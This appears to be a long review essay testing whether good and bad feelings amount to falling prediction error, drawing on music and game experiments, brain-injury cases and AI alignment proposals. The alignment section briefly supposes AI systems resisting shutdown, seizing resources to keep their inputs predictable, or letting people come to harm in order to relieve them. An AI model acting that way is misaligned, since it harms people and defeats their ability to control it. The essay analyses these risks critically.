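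A defender can reply that people enjoy errors they can learn from. *The Pleasurable Urge to Move to Music* gives the example of scat singing, in which a vocalist improvises with nonsense syllables. A listener may not expect it in the middle of a jazz standard, but she can easily fit it into what she knows about jazz, whereas in a heavy metal song it would probably irritate her. This reply explains the results if listeners reduce their error soon after a surprising chord, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether they do.

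*Bodily maps of uncertainty and surprise in musical chord progression* compared chord progressions that all ended with low uncertainty and low surprise. Some had been predictable from the start, while others had begun with high uncertainty and high surprise. Listeners rated the first kind more positively, although the second should have been more pleasant if falling prediction error feels good. However, the researchers did not design the experiment to test this idea, and an unpleasant beginning may have lowered the rating of the whole progression.

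Brain scans leave the role of reward in musical pleasure unclear. Cheung's team found that activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, varied with uncertainty but not with the combination of uncertainty and surprise. In the Max Planck Society's *The science of a billboard hit song*, Stefan Koelsch, the senior researcher, suggests that the region may not itself produce the pleasure. But the study of complete pieces found that the region responded more strongly to surprises in people who enjoyed the music more.

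People can also welcome sensory surprise when they watch sport. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing* reports that greater surprise went with greater enjoyment of a game. A defender of the free energy account could say that spectators expect excitement and would find a dull game surprising. To test that, researchers would have to measure, before the game, how exciting each spectator expected it to be.

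### Getting better at a game

If falling prediction error feels good, people should enjoy tasks at which they are improving. *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) examined ratings of more than 260,000 levels from three video games. Players preferred levels of intermediate difficulty in all three, as the theory predicts. The preference fits other theories too, and the data did not show how much any individual player had learned.

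Brändle and colleagues ran an experiment in which 98 people guessed numbers produced by a series of machines. Each machine's numbers varied around a fixed average, with a variance of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Pay did not depend on performance, and participants could leave a machine after three guesses. They stayed longest with machines whose variance was 1. In a similar experiment, 44 people uncovered numbers on a grid, and they explored longest when the numbers were fairly easy to predict from their neighbours. They also explored longer when the numbers were high, although the points were worthless, so learning was not their only reason to continue.

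*Mastering uncertainty* takes the idea that people feel good when error falls *faster than expected* and applies it to video games. If that is right, players should particularly enjoy levels that are easier than they expected. But in *Super Mario Maker*, where the creator of each level labels its difficulty, players gave the best ratings to levels whose difficulty matched the label. Similarly, people in the guessing experiment stayed longest with machines about as variable as the ones they had seen before.

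Brändle and colleagues regard this as evidence against the "faster than expected" account. The *Super Mario Maker* result is stronger evidence than the number of guesses because it uses ratings. The number of guesses measures how long people stayed rather than how good each moment felt. Someone who quickly works out an unexpectedly easy machine may enjoy it a lot, then leave because they have nothing more to learn. In the researchers' simulation, an agent that left when its learning slowed also preferred different machines depending on the variance it had assumed at the start.

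Other experiments measure feeling more directly. Geana and colleagues, whose task Brändle and colleagues adapted, asked people how bored they were while guessing numbers. People were least bored when the numbers varied around an average they could learn, and more bored when the numbers were certain or random. Cutting and colleagues, whom Brändle and colleagues also cite, adjusted a game's difficulty so that players could not make progress, and found no relation between enjoyment and how well the difficulty suited the player's skill. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues showed that people consider their progress when choosing what to work on, though these choices are not reports of pleasure.

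People can also enjoy doing something well without doing it better than before. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, participants controlled a moving cursor, and the experimenters adjusted its speed to keep the success rate at about 69%. Each success still pleased the participants. A model with both money and performance explained 26% of the variation in happiness on average, compared with 19% for money alone and 9% for performance alone.

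### What each definition predicts

The table compares the definitions on three events. We assume that a person's expectations come from experience, and that she has preferences only where the definition includes them.

| Valence defined as | An unexpected prize | A feared event that arrives as expected | A puzzle being solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling free energy | Unpleasant at first | Neutral | Pleasant |
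| Error falling faster than expected | Unpleasant at first, then pleasant if it quickly makes sense | Neutral | Pleasant if progress is faster than expected |
| Growing confidence in a plan | Pleasant if it supports the plan | Neutral if no plan could avoid it | Pleasant if the approach is working |
| Rising precision | Unpleasant | Neutral or pleasant | Pleasant |
| An outcome better than expected | Pleasant | Neutral | Pleasant if success was in doubt |
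| Internal signals making the body more responsive | Pleasant if such signals register a benefit | Unpleasant | Neutral unless such signals change |

The last row is Balduzzi's definition of valence, which he distinguishes from progress towards goals or better beliefs. Under this definition, solving a puzzle has no valence unless it affects signals inside the body.

In many gambling experiments, people found unexpected prizes pleasant. This counts against the accounts based on falling free energy and rising precision, unless their supporters add preferences. There is less evidence about feared events. Students who correctly predicted a low grade felt somewhat worse than those who correctly predicted a high one, and reward itself mattered in Parr and colleagues' experiments. Both results suggest that an expected bad event is still unpleasant, contrary to most entries in the table. A fixed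 expectation of safety or success would explain this, but so would the simpler idea that people dislike bad outcomes.

Van de Cruys gives a reason why confirming even an unwelcome prediction should be good. An animal that prepares for a threat may escape harm if the threat comes, but wastes energy if it doesn't. But being right about a low grade doesn't remove its consequences. Low grades and losses of $2 are also mild compared with the shock that a rat can't avoid, so we can infer little about dread from these results.

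The evidence on boredom and difficulty in puzzles is consistent with most of the definitions, so it can't be used to choose between them. No published experiment appears to have tested Hesp and colleagues' definition by measuring people's confidence in a plan together with their feelings.

### The comparison that is missing

No study seems to have fitted both a free energy model of valence and a reward-based model to the same people's ratings. Parr and colleagues compared three explanations, all concerning reward. Ushio, Onishi and Yanagisawa (2026), in *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements*, calculated the "pleasantness" of 1,059 food advertisements from how much each scene would change a simulated viewer's beliefs. They did not ask any viewers how they felt, and they say the method still needs to be checked against ratings.

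Applying their measure to the earlier example of the shivering animal also shows why such a check matters. Beliefs have to change by 0.323 nats when the animal shivers and by only 0.069 nats when it doesn't. If larger changes were more pleasant, shivering would be the more pleasant observation.

A decisive study would vary how predictable events are independently of how good they are. Participants could watch a series of cards, each showing a symbol and a sum of money. The symbols would sometimes follow a rule that people could learn and sometimes be random, while the payments would follow separate odds. Before each card, participants would predict the symbol and the payment and say how sure they were. After some cards, they would rate their feelings immediately and again a few seconds later, so that researchers could distinguish the effect of the surprise from the effect of making sense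 of it.

From these predictions, the researchers could calculate each person's free energy, confidence and reward prediction error. They could fit each definition to half the ratings and see which one best predicted the other half. They would need to measure preferences beforehand, from separate choices, because otherwise they could choose preferences that made the free energy model imitate the reward-based one. They should also ask some people how they feel in general and others how the card made them feel, because the wording of the question matters.

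If people felt better as the symbols became predictable while the payments stayed the same, reward prediction error could not fully explain how they felt. If only the payments mattered, ordinary sensory error would have little to do with pleasure in this task. Solms could still object that symbols on cards have nothing to do with biological needs. To test his version, the researchers could make participants thirsty, replace the money with sips of water, and include some participants who know for certain that no water is coming.

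## What patients and injuries show about need and feeling

Evidence about where feeling arises comes largely from people who already have an injury or illness, because experimenters can't remove part of a person's brain to see whether she still feels anything. Solms uses such cases to argue that feeling arises in the upper brainstem, the top of the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, where the brain also monitors the body's needs. Some other patients don't feel serious damage to their bodies, and others feel pain in a limb they no longer have.

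### Children born without most of their cortex

Many neuroscientists think consciousness depends on the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Children with hydranencephaly lose most of their cortex before birth, for example through a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Merker (2007) objects to the routine classification of these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware, because the classification is based on the assumption that awareness requires a cortex.

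Alan Shewmon and colleagues assessed four of these children at home and reported in 1999 that all four were conscious. According to *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?* (Andersson, 2020), nobody had documented such children's abilities at home before. With their families around them, the children interacted socially and seemed capable of joy and suffering.

Merker read more than 26,000 e-mails from a support group for parents and carers. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video of the children, who were between 10 months and 5 years old. They smiled and laughed, and when they disliked something they fussed, cried or arched their backs. A familiar adult could build up a game until a child went from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children showed pleasure as they kicked trinkets to make a noise or used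 switches to start a favourite toy.

Most children with hydranencephaly keep some cortex, which might explain these reactions. Merker replies that the surviving tissue often includes part of the visual cortex but rarely any auditory cortex, yet the children generally hear better than they see. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Gamper described in 1926, and her case is good evidence that a child can smile without a cortex. She smiled, although an examination after her death found no brain tissue above the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and her thalamus didn't work either.

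In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) surveyed 108 carers online. Of those who answered each question, 96% said their child felt pain, 91% said the child cried and 89% said the child smiled. When asked about general mood, 58 of 98 carers chose "happy", 25 chose "quiet", 13 chose "irritable" and two couldn't tell. The carers were volunteers from support groups, and 29 of the children had died, so some carers were answering from memory. Their reports of crying and smiling are more reliable than their judgements about pain, which they based mostly on crying. Only 9% had seen a child touch or rub a painful part of the body, though severe motor disabilities would make this difficult for many of the children.

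These observations show that people can react differently to good and bad events with little or no cortex. It is harder to establish whether the children feel anything, because they can't describe their experience. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests checking whether their sleep has phases like non-REM sleep and REM sleep, the phase most associated with vivid dreams. But the brainstem plays a large part in producing REM sleep, so a child with an intact brainstem might have both phases without experiencing anything.

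Some of the children have absence seizures, which are brief lapses of consciousness, and Merker considers this weighty evidence that the children are otherwise conscious. Parents notice when a child is "off talking with the angels" and when she comes back. But the parents are seeing a lapse in responsiveness, and the disagreement is about whether these children's responsiveness involves experience.

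Others think the children have a limited kind of consciousness. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes an argument by Smith that they have experiences but lack the usual cognitive access to them, meaning they can't use those experiences in reasoning. He bases this on the children's different emotional reactions to carers and strangers.

Doctors have to decide how to treat these children before the question is settled. Merker reports that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a crying child during an invasive procedure. In a commentary on Merker's article, the paediatrician K. J. S. Anand writes that doctors once routinely operated on newborns without adequate anaesthesia because they thought newborns could not feel pain. He blames a definition of pain that relied too heavily on what patients could say.

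### Injury and stimulation in the brainstem

A small injury to the core of the brainstem can put someone in a coma, whereas even a fairly large injury to the cortex removes only certain abilities. Solms wrote in 2019 that the smallest injuries known to cause coma are in or near the parabrachial nuclei, clusters of nerve cells that help monitor the body. In 2018, Solms and Friston placed the smallest such injury in the periaqueductal grey, where Solms thinks the brain evaluates unmet needs. Both structures are in the upper brainstem, so his general argument doesn't depend on which location is right, though the evidence is less precise than either statement suggests.

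Solms and Friston also write that electrically stimulating the periaqueductal grey produces the most intense feelings known. Patients can describe what stimulation deep in the brain makes them feel. In one case Solms cites, surgeons stimulated the substantia nigra, a structure in the midbrain, and the patient became severely depressed.

These observations support Solms's account of how a need becomes a feeling. Structures in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a region just above it, detect departures from the body's set points. If a person is short of water and automatic adjustments aren't enough, the brainstem's arousal system activates the rest of the brain, and she feels thirsty and looks for something to drink. Solms argues that this arousal already includes a feeling that depends on the need, so it is more than general wakefulness.

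The parabrachial nuclei are good evidence that need and feeling are connected, because they monitor the body and damage near them can end consciousness. But the brainstem also helps regulate blood pressure, which people don't feel. A need therefore isn't felt just because it is regulated in the same region as arousal, and Solms has to rely on his argument that feeling begins when an organism must rank its needs.

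### Whether the brainstem generates feeling

The neuroscientist Christof Koch describes these brainstem structures as "enablers" of consciousness that don't provide its contents. The brainstem might keep the cortex active while the cortex produces feelings, just as a power cable keeps a television on but doesn't produce the picture. Brainstem injuries would cause coma whether Solms or Koch was right.

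The evidence from stimulation also fits both views, because the patients who describe their feelings have a cortex that receives signals from the brainstem. Electrical stimulation of the optic nerve can make a person see flashes, but this doesn't show that seeing happens in the nerve. Mood-altering drugs don't settle the question either, because many act on chemicals that brainstem cells release throughout the brain, including the cortex, where the resulting feelings could arise.

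Solms replies that animals and children without a cortex still show emotion. If they feel it, the brainstem does more than enable the cortex to feel. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is incomplete because none of the patients who lack a cortex can report whether they feel anything.

He also says that the evidence meets the standard of double dissociation, which requires one injury that removes one ability and spares a second, and another injury that does the reverse. Loss of the cortex may spare basic feeling while removing more complex thought, but a brainstem injury that causes coma removes both. Solms himself describes cortical consciousness as depending on the brainstem but not the other way around, and Koch could accept this one-way dependence.

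Solms has better evidence from patients with damage to the insula, a region of cortex that some researchers consider essential for feeling. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits*, by Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, quotes an interview with a patient who had lost the insula on both sides to encephalitis. When the interviewer suggested that the patient wasn't there, the patient replied, "I'd say you've gone blind and deaf." The case counts strongly against theories that require the insula for a sense of self. Solms and Panksepp acknowledge that it doesn't rule out theories that rely on the rest of the cortex.

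Some of Merker's critics accept part of his view. *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007) agrees that the brainstem is crucial for being awake, but argues that experience seems to require the thalamus and cortex. Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues propose that the midbrain supports a brief, primitive form of consciousness related to alertness and shifts of attention. They doubt that the midbrain is enough for awareness of objects, because its cells that respond to sight mostly detect movement and changes in light.

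*The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* notes that injuries to different parts of the cortex can leave patients equally unresponsive. This suggests that consciousness depends on a process involving many cortical areas. But an unresponsive patient may still be conscious, so this evidence also depends on inferring experience from behaviour.

Feeling could reflect bodily needs even if Koch is right, because the brainstem could send signals about those needs to the cortex. The dispute therefore matters more for Solms's explanation of where feeling arises than for the claim that feeling is related to need.

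### Injury without pain and pain without injury

Balduzzi, who modelled some disorders of pain in his simulated body, draws on earlier medical reports for the conditions in this table.

| Condition | What happens to the body | What the person feels |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | Children injure themselves badly | No pain from the injury |
| Pain asymbolia | The person receives a painful stimulus | Pain that isn't unpleasant |
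| Phantom limb pain | The painful limb is missing | Pain, which can be severe |
| Stroke in the cortex | A large area of brain tissue can die | Often no pain |
| Central poststroke pain | A stroke damages pathways that carry signals from the body | Pain, which can be severe |
| General anaesthesia during surgery | A surgeon cuts tissue | Normally nothing |

Children with congenital insensitivity to pain lack working pain receptors, so an injury can be bad for them without feeling bad. They keep injuring themselves, which shows why pain is useful. Free energy also depends on the signals an agent receives, so their free energy may not rise until they notice the wound. The condition is therefore a stronger objection to using free energy as a measure of harm than to using it as a measure of feeling.

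Brain tissue has no pain receptors, which is why surgeons can operate on the brains of patients who are awake. A stroke can be painless and still leave someone unable to speak. The patient may well become frustrated later, when she tries to speak and can't. This frustration would fit a theory based on prediction error, but it is a response to being unable to speak rather than to the loss of brain tissue itself.

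Phantom limb pain shows that a person can feel pain in a place where there is no current damage. Injured nerves in the remaining part of the limb may contribute, so it doesn't show that pain can occur without any damage. Similarly, in central poststroke pain the brain is damaged, but the hand or foot that hurts may be healthy.

In pain asymbolia, a person senses pain but doesn't find it unpleasant, so the unpleasantness must depend on more than receiving a signal about damage. The condition often follows damage in or near the insula, which suggests that the cortex contributes to at least one unpleasant feeling, and this is a problem for Solms. The patient who lost both insulas shows that this region isn't necessary for a sense of self, but other people may still need it to find pain unpleasant.

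General anaesthesia is a weaker case of harm without feeling, because it removes all experience. Balduzzi notes that pain receptors still fire during surgery, but their signals no longer change what the brain does. A patient given a drug that only blocks her muscles can lie just as still while suffering acutely. Observers can therefore miss feeling if they judge by behaviour, although the main worry about the children without a cortex is that observers might see feeling where there is none.

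Together these cases rule out any theory in which bodily harm and unpleasant feeling are the same thing. Solms can accommodate most of them by saying that a feeling depends on what the brain registers about a need. Asymbolia is harder for him to accommodate, because the brain registers the painful stimulus but the person doesn't mind it.

### Hunger and the pleasure of food

The physiologist Michel Cabanac reported in 1971 that the same food is more pleasant when a person is hungry than when she is full. The pleasure therefore can't depend only on the food. It also can't depend only on how surprising the taste is, because a familiar soup is as predictable after a large meal as before one. This is good evidence that some pleasures depend on the body's needs.

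The first mouthful tastes good long before the food has met the need. Artificial sweeteners can taste good while supplying almost no energy. So even this kind of pleasure follows signals that usually predict a benefit but can be wrong.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning can also explain Cabanac's finding, as Balduzzi's theory and the free energy account can. In this theory, reward is a reduction in the distance between the body's state and its set point. If larger departures from the set point count disproportionately, a meal is more rewarding when a person is hungrier. Cabanac's finding provides little evidence about pleasures with no obvious connection to a bodily need, such as hearing a surprising chord.

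### Why these cases don't measure free energy

To calculate a patient's free energy, researchers would need to specify her generative model, including its precisions, and estimate what she believes about her body. Clinicians recorded where the damage was, whether a child cried or smiled, and what patients said, but none of these observations shows whether free energy went up or down.

Without such a calculation, a theorist can explain almost any case after learning what the patient feels. For example, phantom limb pain might be a persistent error, because the brain still expects signals from the missing limb, but a dentist's injection also removes expected signals from the lip, and numbness doesn't usually hurt. Pain asymbolia might occur because the brain gives the pain signal low precision, but if a patient can still accurately judge the pain's strength, her brain seems to treat the signal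 as reliable.

Researchers could test the second explanation by applying heat to the skin of people with and without asymbolia. Each person would predict the temperature, say how confident she was, and then rate how hot and how unpleasant it felt. If the two groups made the same errors with the same confidence but only one group found the heat unpleasant, sensory prediction error and its precision would not explain the difference.

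Arousal is easier to measure, and doctors already rate it on a 15-point scale. Solms and Friston equate arousal with precision, but that claim is part of the theory being tested, so using arousal to estimate free energy would assume what the researchers wanted to find out. Arousal also can't show whether a feeling is good or bad, because it is high in both terror and delight.

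## Using the idea to ground human values and machine goals

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial agents to act according to human values. One obstacle is that nobody has described those values precisely. If "good" and "bad" were names for low and high prediction error, researchers could in principle find out what people value by measuring prediction error in their brains. The idea also raises a question about the artificial agents themselves, because many already work by reducing prediction error.

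### Good and bad as signals in the brain

Most methods for teaching values to a machine start from what people do. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) explain why behaviour isn't enough. A person's actions depend on her beliefs as well as her values, so someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food or may think the place is closed. Unless an observer knows how she forms her beliefs, many combinations of beliefs and values will fit what she does, as with the deer that avoided the water hole. They don't think asking her solves the problem, because self-reports are a poor measure of preferences. They also criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. In their view, this replaces the missing description of human values with human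 raters.

G Gordon Worley III, who writes about AI alignment, proposed looking for values inside the brain. He describes the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each of which compares its input with a prediction. A system sends a positive signal when its error is low, a negative signal when it is high, and a neutral one when it has too little information. As these signals travel up the hierarchy, people experience them and call the experience "good", "bad" or "neutral". People have mixed feelings when some systems send positive signals and others send negative ones. On this view, people whose behaviour is hard to predict seem creepy, and familiar things feel good by definition.

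Worley thought this would require less guesswork than inferring values from behaviour, because instruments could measure the signals directly. It would also work for people who act irrationally. Inferring values from behaviour requires deciding which of a person's choices were mistakes, which can't be determined from the choices alone.

His proposal uses the level of error, whereas most of the simulated agents described earlier compute valence from a change. This explains why a constant toothache stays unpleasant, but not why the overheated mammal might enjoy wading into the river.

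### Wanting and predicting

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected that evolution probably didn't produce creatures that dislike prediction error. Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning often add a reward for entering unpredictable states, because the agents otherwise explore too little. If animals faced the same problem, we would expect evolution to have given them some liking for error. A defender can say that an agent explores now to predict better later. Demski replied that such an agent still has less reason to explore than one rewarded for unpredictability.

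Worley answered that one of the brain's control systems may monitor the others. This system would expect a certain number of negative signals and, if there were too few, send one of its own, which the person would feel as restlessness. Demski doubted this would work, because the monitoring system would have to outweigh all the others, which would be steering away from error. He thought curiosity more likely follows the *change* in prediction error, which fits the finding that people stay longest with games in which they can make progress.

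The monitoring system also makes the proposal harder to test, because it lets the proposal explain both why someone enjoys a routine (her errors are low) and why the routine bores her (her errors are too low). Neither observation could count against the proposal unless Worley said in advance how many errors she expects.

Demski added that it is easy to overestimate how much people like predictability. A man who has found three breakfasts he enjoys will keep eating them, which makes his breakfast fairly easy to predict, but he may care only about the taste. Any agent that has learned how to get what it wants will tend to repeat itself, whatever it wants.

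Demski also objected that people treat wanting and predicting differently when they plan. A woman who predicts that her sister will come to a wedding books a room for her. If she only *wants* her sister to come, she phones to persuade her and may hold off on booking the room. A theory that treats both states as predictions has to explain why they lead to different behaviour.

The idea also has to explain how a fixed prediction produces a plan. Demski argued that freezing one prediction in a network that learns to predict gives the network a belief it can't correct. To make the prediction come true, some part of the system has to choose actions for their later effect on the error, as a reinforcement learner does. Another commenter's partial answer was that some of a person's prediction errors concern a whole sequence. For example, someone who thinks a group is about to sing "Happy Birthday"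 is predicting the next half-minute as well as the next note. This could explain how people carry out familiar sequences, but not how they find a new route to a goal.

Worley later said that he had often used "prediction" to mean a set point, and that he was happy to use the latter term if it avoided confusion. He thought that some set points come from evolution and change slowly or not at all. Such set points answer the dark room objection as the fixed expectations discussed earlier do. But a set point that the world has to match is a goal, so the proposal now amounts to the claim that things are good when they match the brain's goals. Researchers would still have to find out what all those goals are to tell a machine what people value.

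Demski therefore suggested saying that the brain minimises "some kind of error", without insisting that the error is a failed prediction. Worley's version is no simpler, because he has to list the ways the brain's "predictions" differ from what it actually expects.

### Valence without prediction error

In a follow-up, *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley wrote that prediction error had helped him reach his view but wasn't central to it. His main claim was that human values are rooted in valence. He took much of his evidence from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that all good and bad feelings belong on a single scale. For example, the painkiller Tylenol can dull grief and pleasure as well as physical pain. A moderate pain can even feel pleasant if it is milder than the person expected.

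Carruthers thinks that valence represents value, much as the experience of red represents a colour. Worley instead holds that the brain constructs values from valence, and that having a value is what it is like to add up many valence signals.

Worley then gives a formal model in which a person's brain contains many functions, each of which takes the world as she perceives it and returns a number. Another function combines these numbers into a total, and ranking possible worlds by their totals gives her preferences. An AI would be aligned if its utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, fit this ranking. Worley prefers this approach because valence is observable in principle, so the remaining problems are for neuroscience to solve rather than philosophy. He also notes, as limitations, that the model describes a person's values only at one moment and that no brain could rank every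 possible world.

The restriction to one moment is a problem if valence is a rate, as Joffily and Coricelli define it. Someone whose terrible situation is easing would then have a higher valence than someone who has been well throughout. An AI that ranked situations by valence could have a reason to let people get into trouble so that it could relieve them. Worley treats a state of the world as including the events that led to it, so his ranking could take the earlier trouble into account, but the model has no rule for how much the past should count.

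Another objection, from a commenter on the original proposal, was that people mostly want things to happen in the world, not in their brains, and that an AI told to produce good brain signals could give everyone heroin. To rule this out, the AI would have to learn which circumstances count as normal for the signal, and that depends on human judgement. Worley replied that people's objections to heroin are also computed in their brains, so a complete account of valence would include them. Even so, someone has to decide whether a person's horror beforehand should outweigh her pleasure afterwards, because measuring both signals doesn't settle that.

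Valence may also be the smaller part of what an AI needs to know about human values. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge, a critic of expected free energy, argues that these values are found mainly in a learned, largely linguistic model of the world. Culture and personal history shape the concepts in this model, and a separate system connected to basic rewards helps attach positive or negative valence to them. If Millidge is right, measuring valence could show that someone reacts badly to injustice but not what they consider unjust.

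### Starting with a worm

Sennesh and Ramstead also want to base alignment on valence, but they begin with a much simpler animal. They suggest that valence first evolved to connect an animal's internal condition with its movement towards or away from things. They think the nervous system later used the same method to steer the body through a space of internal signals, such as those for hunger and heat.

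They propose testing this on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm whose nervous system researchers have completely mapped. The worm can link one cue with another but doesn't associate cues across time. Its movements therefore reflect what it senses now and not a belief about the future, which removes the ambiguity between beliefs and values. Some of its sensory neurons respond to relative changes in concentration:

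r(t) ≈ d/dt ln γ(z(t))

Here z is the worm's position and γ is the concentration of an attractive substance there. If the concentration doubles in one second, the average signal is ln 2, or about 0.693, per second, whether it went from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. If the worm goes back the way it came, the signal becomes negative. The worm can use this signal to move towards food without knowing where the food is, and researchers could try to infer how the concentration varies from the way the worm moves.

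This is a sensible place to start, but the worm is easy to study because it lacks the long-run predictions that make human values difficult. Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that in mice and people, learned associations make behaviour depend on such predictions. The landscape also shows only what attracts the worm, so a poison that smelled like food would appear as a hill to climb.

### An AI that only predicts

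Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, hopes that the right architecture would make it unnecessary to specify human values. He worries that "bad actors" would ignore any policy of building only AI that shares our values. He argues that future general AI will work by predictive processing, perhaps because engineers choose to build it that way, because it is the easiest way to create AI, or because nothing else can produce general intelligence. He also argues that such an AI would come to share our moral motivations, whatever motivations it started with.

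The reasoning is roughly that the AI would learn its predictions from human behaviour and then act to make them come true. Most human behaviour is reasonably decent, and people very rarely try to take over the world, let alone succeed. The AI would therefore predict that it will behave decently, and would act to fulfil that prediction.

Millidge replied in 2022 that an AI of this kind would probably be safe but nearly useless, because it would behave like an average person and there are already many people. People want advanced AI to do things that humans can't, so developers would give it goals. Predictive processing doesn't prevent this, because it specifies how to reduce errors but not which things to compare when measuring them. A system that compares its sensory data with predictions learned from people will imitate people, while one that compares the state of the world with a state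 its designer has chosen will pursue that state, whatever it is.

Even the first kind may be less safe than Ratoff and Millidge suppose. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, points out that a powerful predictor able to influence its surroundings could learn to seize resources so that it received only inputs that were easy to predict. Whether this happens depends on how the system chooses its actions. "Minimising prediction error" describes both a system that imitates people, by doing whatever a person would most likely do, and one that acts to make its *later* observations predictable. The latter has a reason to create an unchanging environment for itself, such as a dark room, and keep everyone else out.

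### One controller, two goals

Millidge's reply relies on the fact that a designer can rewrite a utility function as a prior distribution, which here means the probabilities of the outcomes the agent treats as expected. If U(o) is the utility of outcome o, the rewriting is

p(o) = e^U(o) / Σ e^U(o′)

The sum runs over all the outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of an outcome, −ln p(o), then equals −U(o) plus a constant. For example, utilities of 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047, and surprises of 0.049 and 3.049. The surprises differ by 3, as the utilities do. An agent that avoids surprise under this prior therefore ranks the outcomes in the same order as an agent that seeks utility. To turn a prior into a utility function, the designer takes the logarithm of each probability.

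Suppose a controller runs a greenhouse of seedlings that thrive at 22 °C and die at 45 °C. It can open the vents, do nothing or turn on the heating, and it accurately predicts the temperature each action will produce. It scores each action by multiplying half the squared error by a precision of 0.01, then takes the action with the lowest score.

| Action | Resulting temperature | Score if it expects 22 °C | Score if it expects 45 °C |
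|---|---|---|---|
| Open the vents | 22 °C | 0 | 2.645 |
| Do nothing | 30 °C | 0.320 | 1.125 |
| Turn on the heating | 45 °C | 2.645 | 0 |

If the controller expects 22 °C, it opens the vents and the seedlings grow. If only that number is changed, to 45 °C, it turns on the heating and kills them, yet it minimises prediction error equally well in both cases.

This is a serious problem for Ratoff's claim that an AI would acquire moral motivations whatever it began with. The claim is plausible if the AI's expectations come from human behaviour and it can revise them. But if a bad actor fixes the expectation at 45 °C, evidence about gardeners will not change what the controller does.

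The equivalence between priors and utilities holds for a score that adds up log probabilities, but it can fail for expected free energy, which matters to anyone who wants to use expected free energy to control a machine. The *risk* in expected free energy is a divergence, which is lowest when outcomes occur exactly as often as the preferred distribution specifies. The shivering animal preferred to be warm with a probability of 0.9, and moving into the sun, which left a 10% chance of being cold, had an expected free energy of 0.343. If it could go somewhere that was certain to be warm, its risk would be 0.105 and its ambiguity 0.325, for a total of 0.430. The sun has the lower expected free energy, so the animal should choose it by this score, whereas an animal that maximised utility would choose certain warmth.

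The same thing could happen with a medical system. If its designer specified that patients should survive with probability 0.99, a death rate of 1% would have a risk of zero, and a death rate of zero would have a risk of 0.010. She could make the difference as small as she liked by raising the preferred probability towards 1, but she would have to know that the number specifies how often the outcome should occur as well as how good it is.

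### A machine with needs of its own

Solms wants to build a machine that has its own standard, unlike the greenhouse controller, whose standard comes from whoever set the temperature. He describes the plan on *Engineering Consciousness*, a podcast from the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), which he advises.

Solms argues that some mechanism in the brain causes feeling, so the same mechanism built from other materials should cause it too. He thinks this mechanism is homeostasis in a system with several competing needs. A machine built this way would need power, a suitable temperature and undamaged parts, and its only function would be to keep itself going. Solms says a rise in free energy would then be bad from the machine's point of view, though not from the universe's.

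He contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a single reward function. The needs must also belong to the machine. Timmer's simulated animal Hydar fails this condition, because the food it looks for is a number and the computer runs just as well without it.

Solms also sees the project as a test of his theory. He cites Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", and accepts that if nobody can build such a machine, his explanation of feeling is wrong. Solms says that consciousness can't be observed from outside, even in other people, so any evidence of success would have to be indirect. Researchers would check that the machine has needs and monitors them, record its internal variables, and see whether these predict its behaviour.

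Hydar already passes a small version of this test, but this doesn't show that it feels hungry. Solms points out that when we judge another person to be conscious, we also rely on her having a brain and body like ours. A machine lacks that similarity. His test could therefore show that a machine works as the theory describes, but not that anything working this way feels. A machine that did everything he predicted but felt nothing would still pass, so the test can't easily prove him wrong on this point.

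The experiments would also raise an ethical problem, because they would make the machine suffer if Solms is right. To find out how it ranks its needs, researchers would have to threaten some of them, for example by letting its battery run down while it overheated.

A machine that exists only to keep itself going is also a risk to people, because it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off and may compete with people for electricity. Developers who work on alignment usually want a machine that puts human needs first. Kiefer accepts that machines with real motives would raise concerns about self-interest. He thinks these concerns are at least manageable, because people already know something about using culture and education to pass on values to beings that can have them. He also denies that agency is basically a drive to preserve oneself no matter what.

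### Whether language models have anything at stake

Developers usually train a language model to predict the next piece of a text by reducing its average surprise. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and that word comes next, the surprise is 6.91 nats. The average is higher on a page full of misprints than on a nursery rhyme the model has memorized.

Few people would accept that misprints are bad for a language model or that a familiar nursery rhyme is good for it. Yet both would follow if a rise in average prediction error were bad, and a fall good, for any system built to reduce it. Solms can again reply that only errors about a system's own needs count, but then the unmet need makes the situation bad, and the error is only a sign of that need.

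Balduzzi excludes language models because they don't sustain themselves. His reasoning covers their weights (the numbers they learn in training) as well as their power supply. Damage to the weights can make a model's responses worse, but the model does nothing to avoid or repair the damage.

This reason depends on what a language model does rather than what it is made of, so engineers could weaken the reason by connecting a model to software that lets it check its weights for corruption and restore them from a backup. The model would still have to meet Balduzzi's other conditions for valence, but the example raises the same doubt as his two robots, because a maintenance routine seems too small a change to give a text predictor something to lose.

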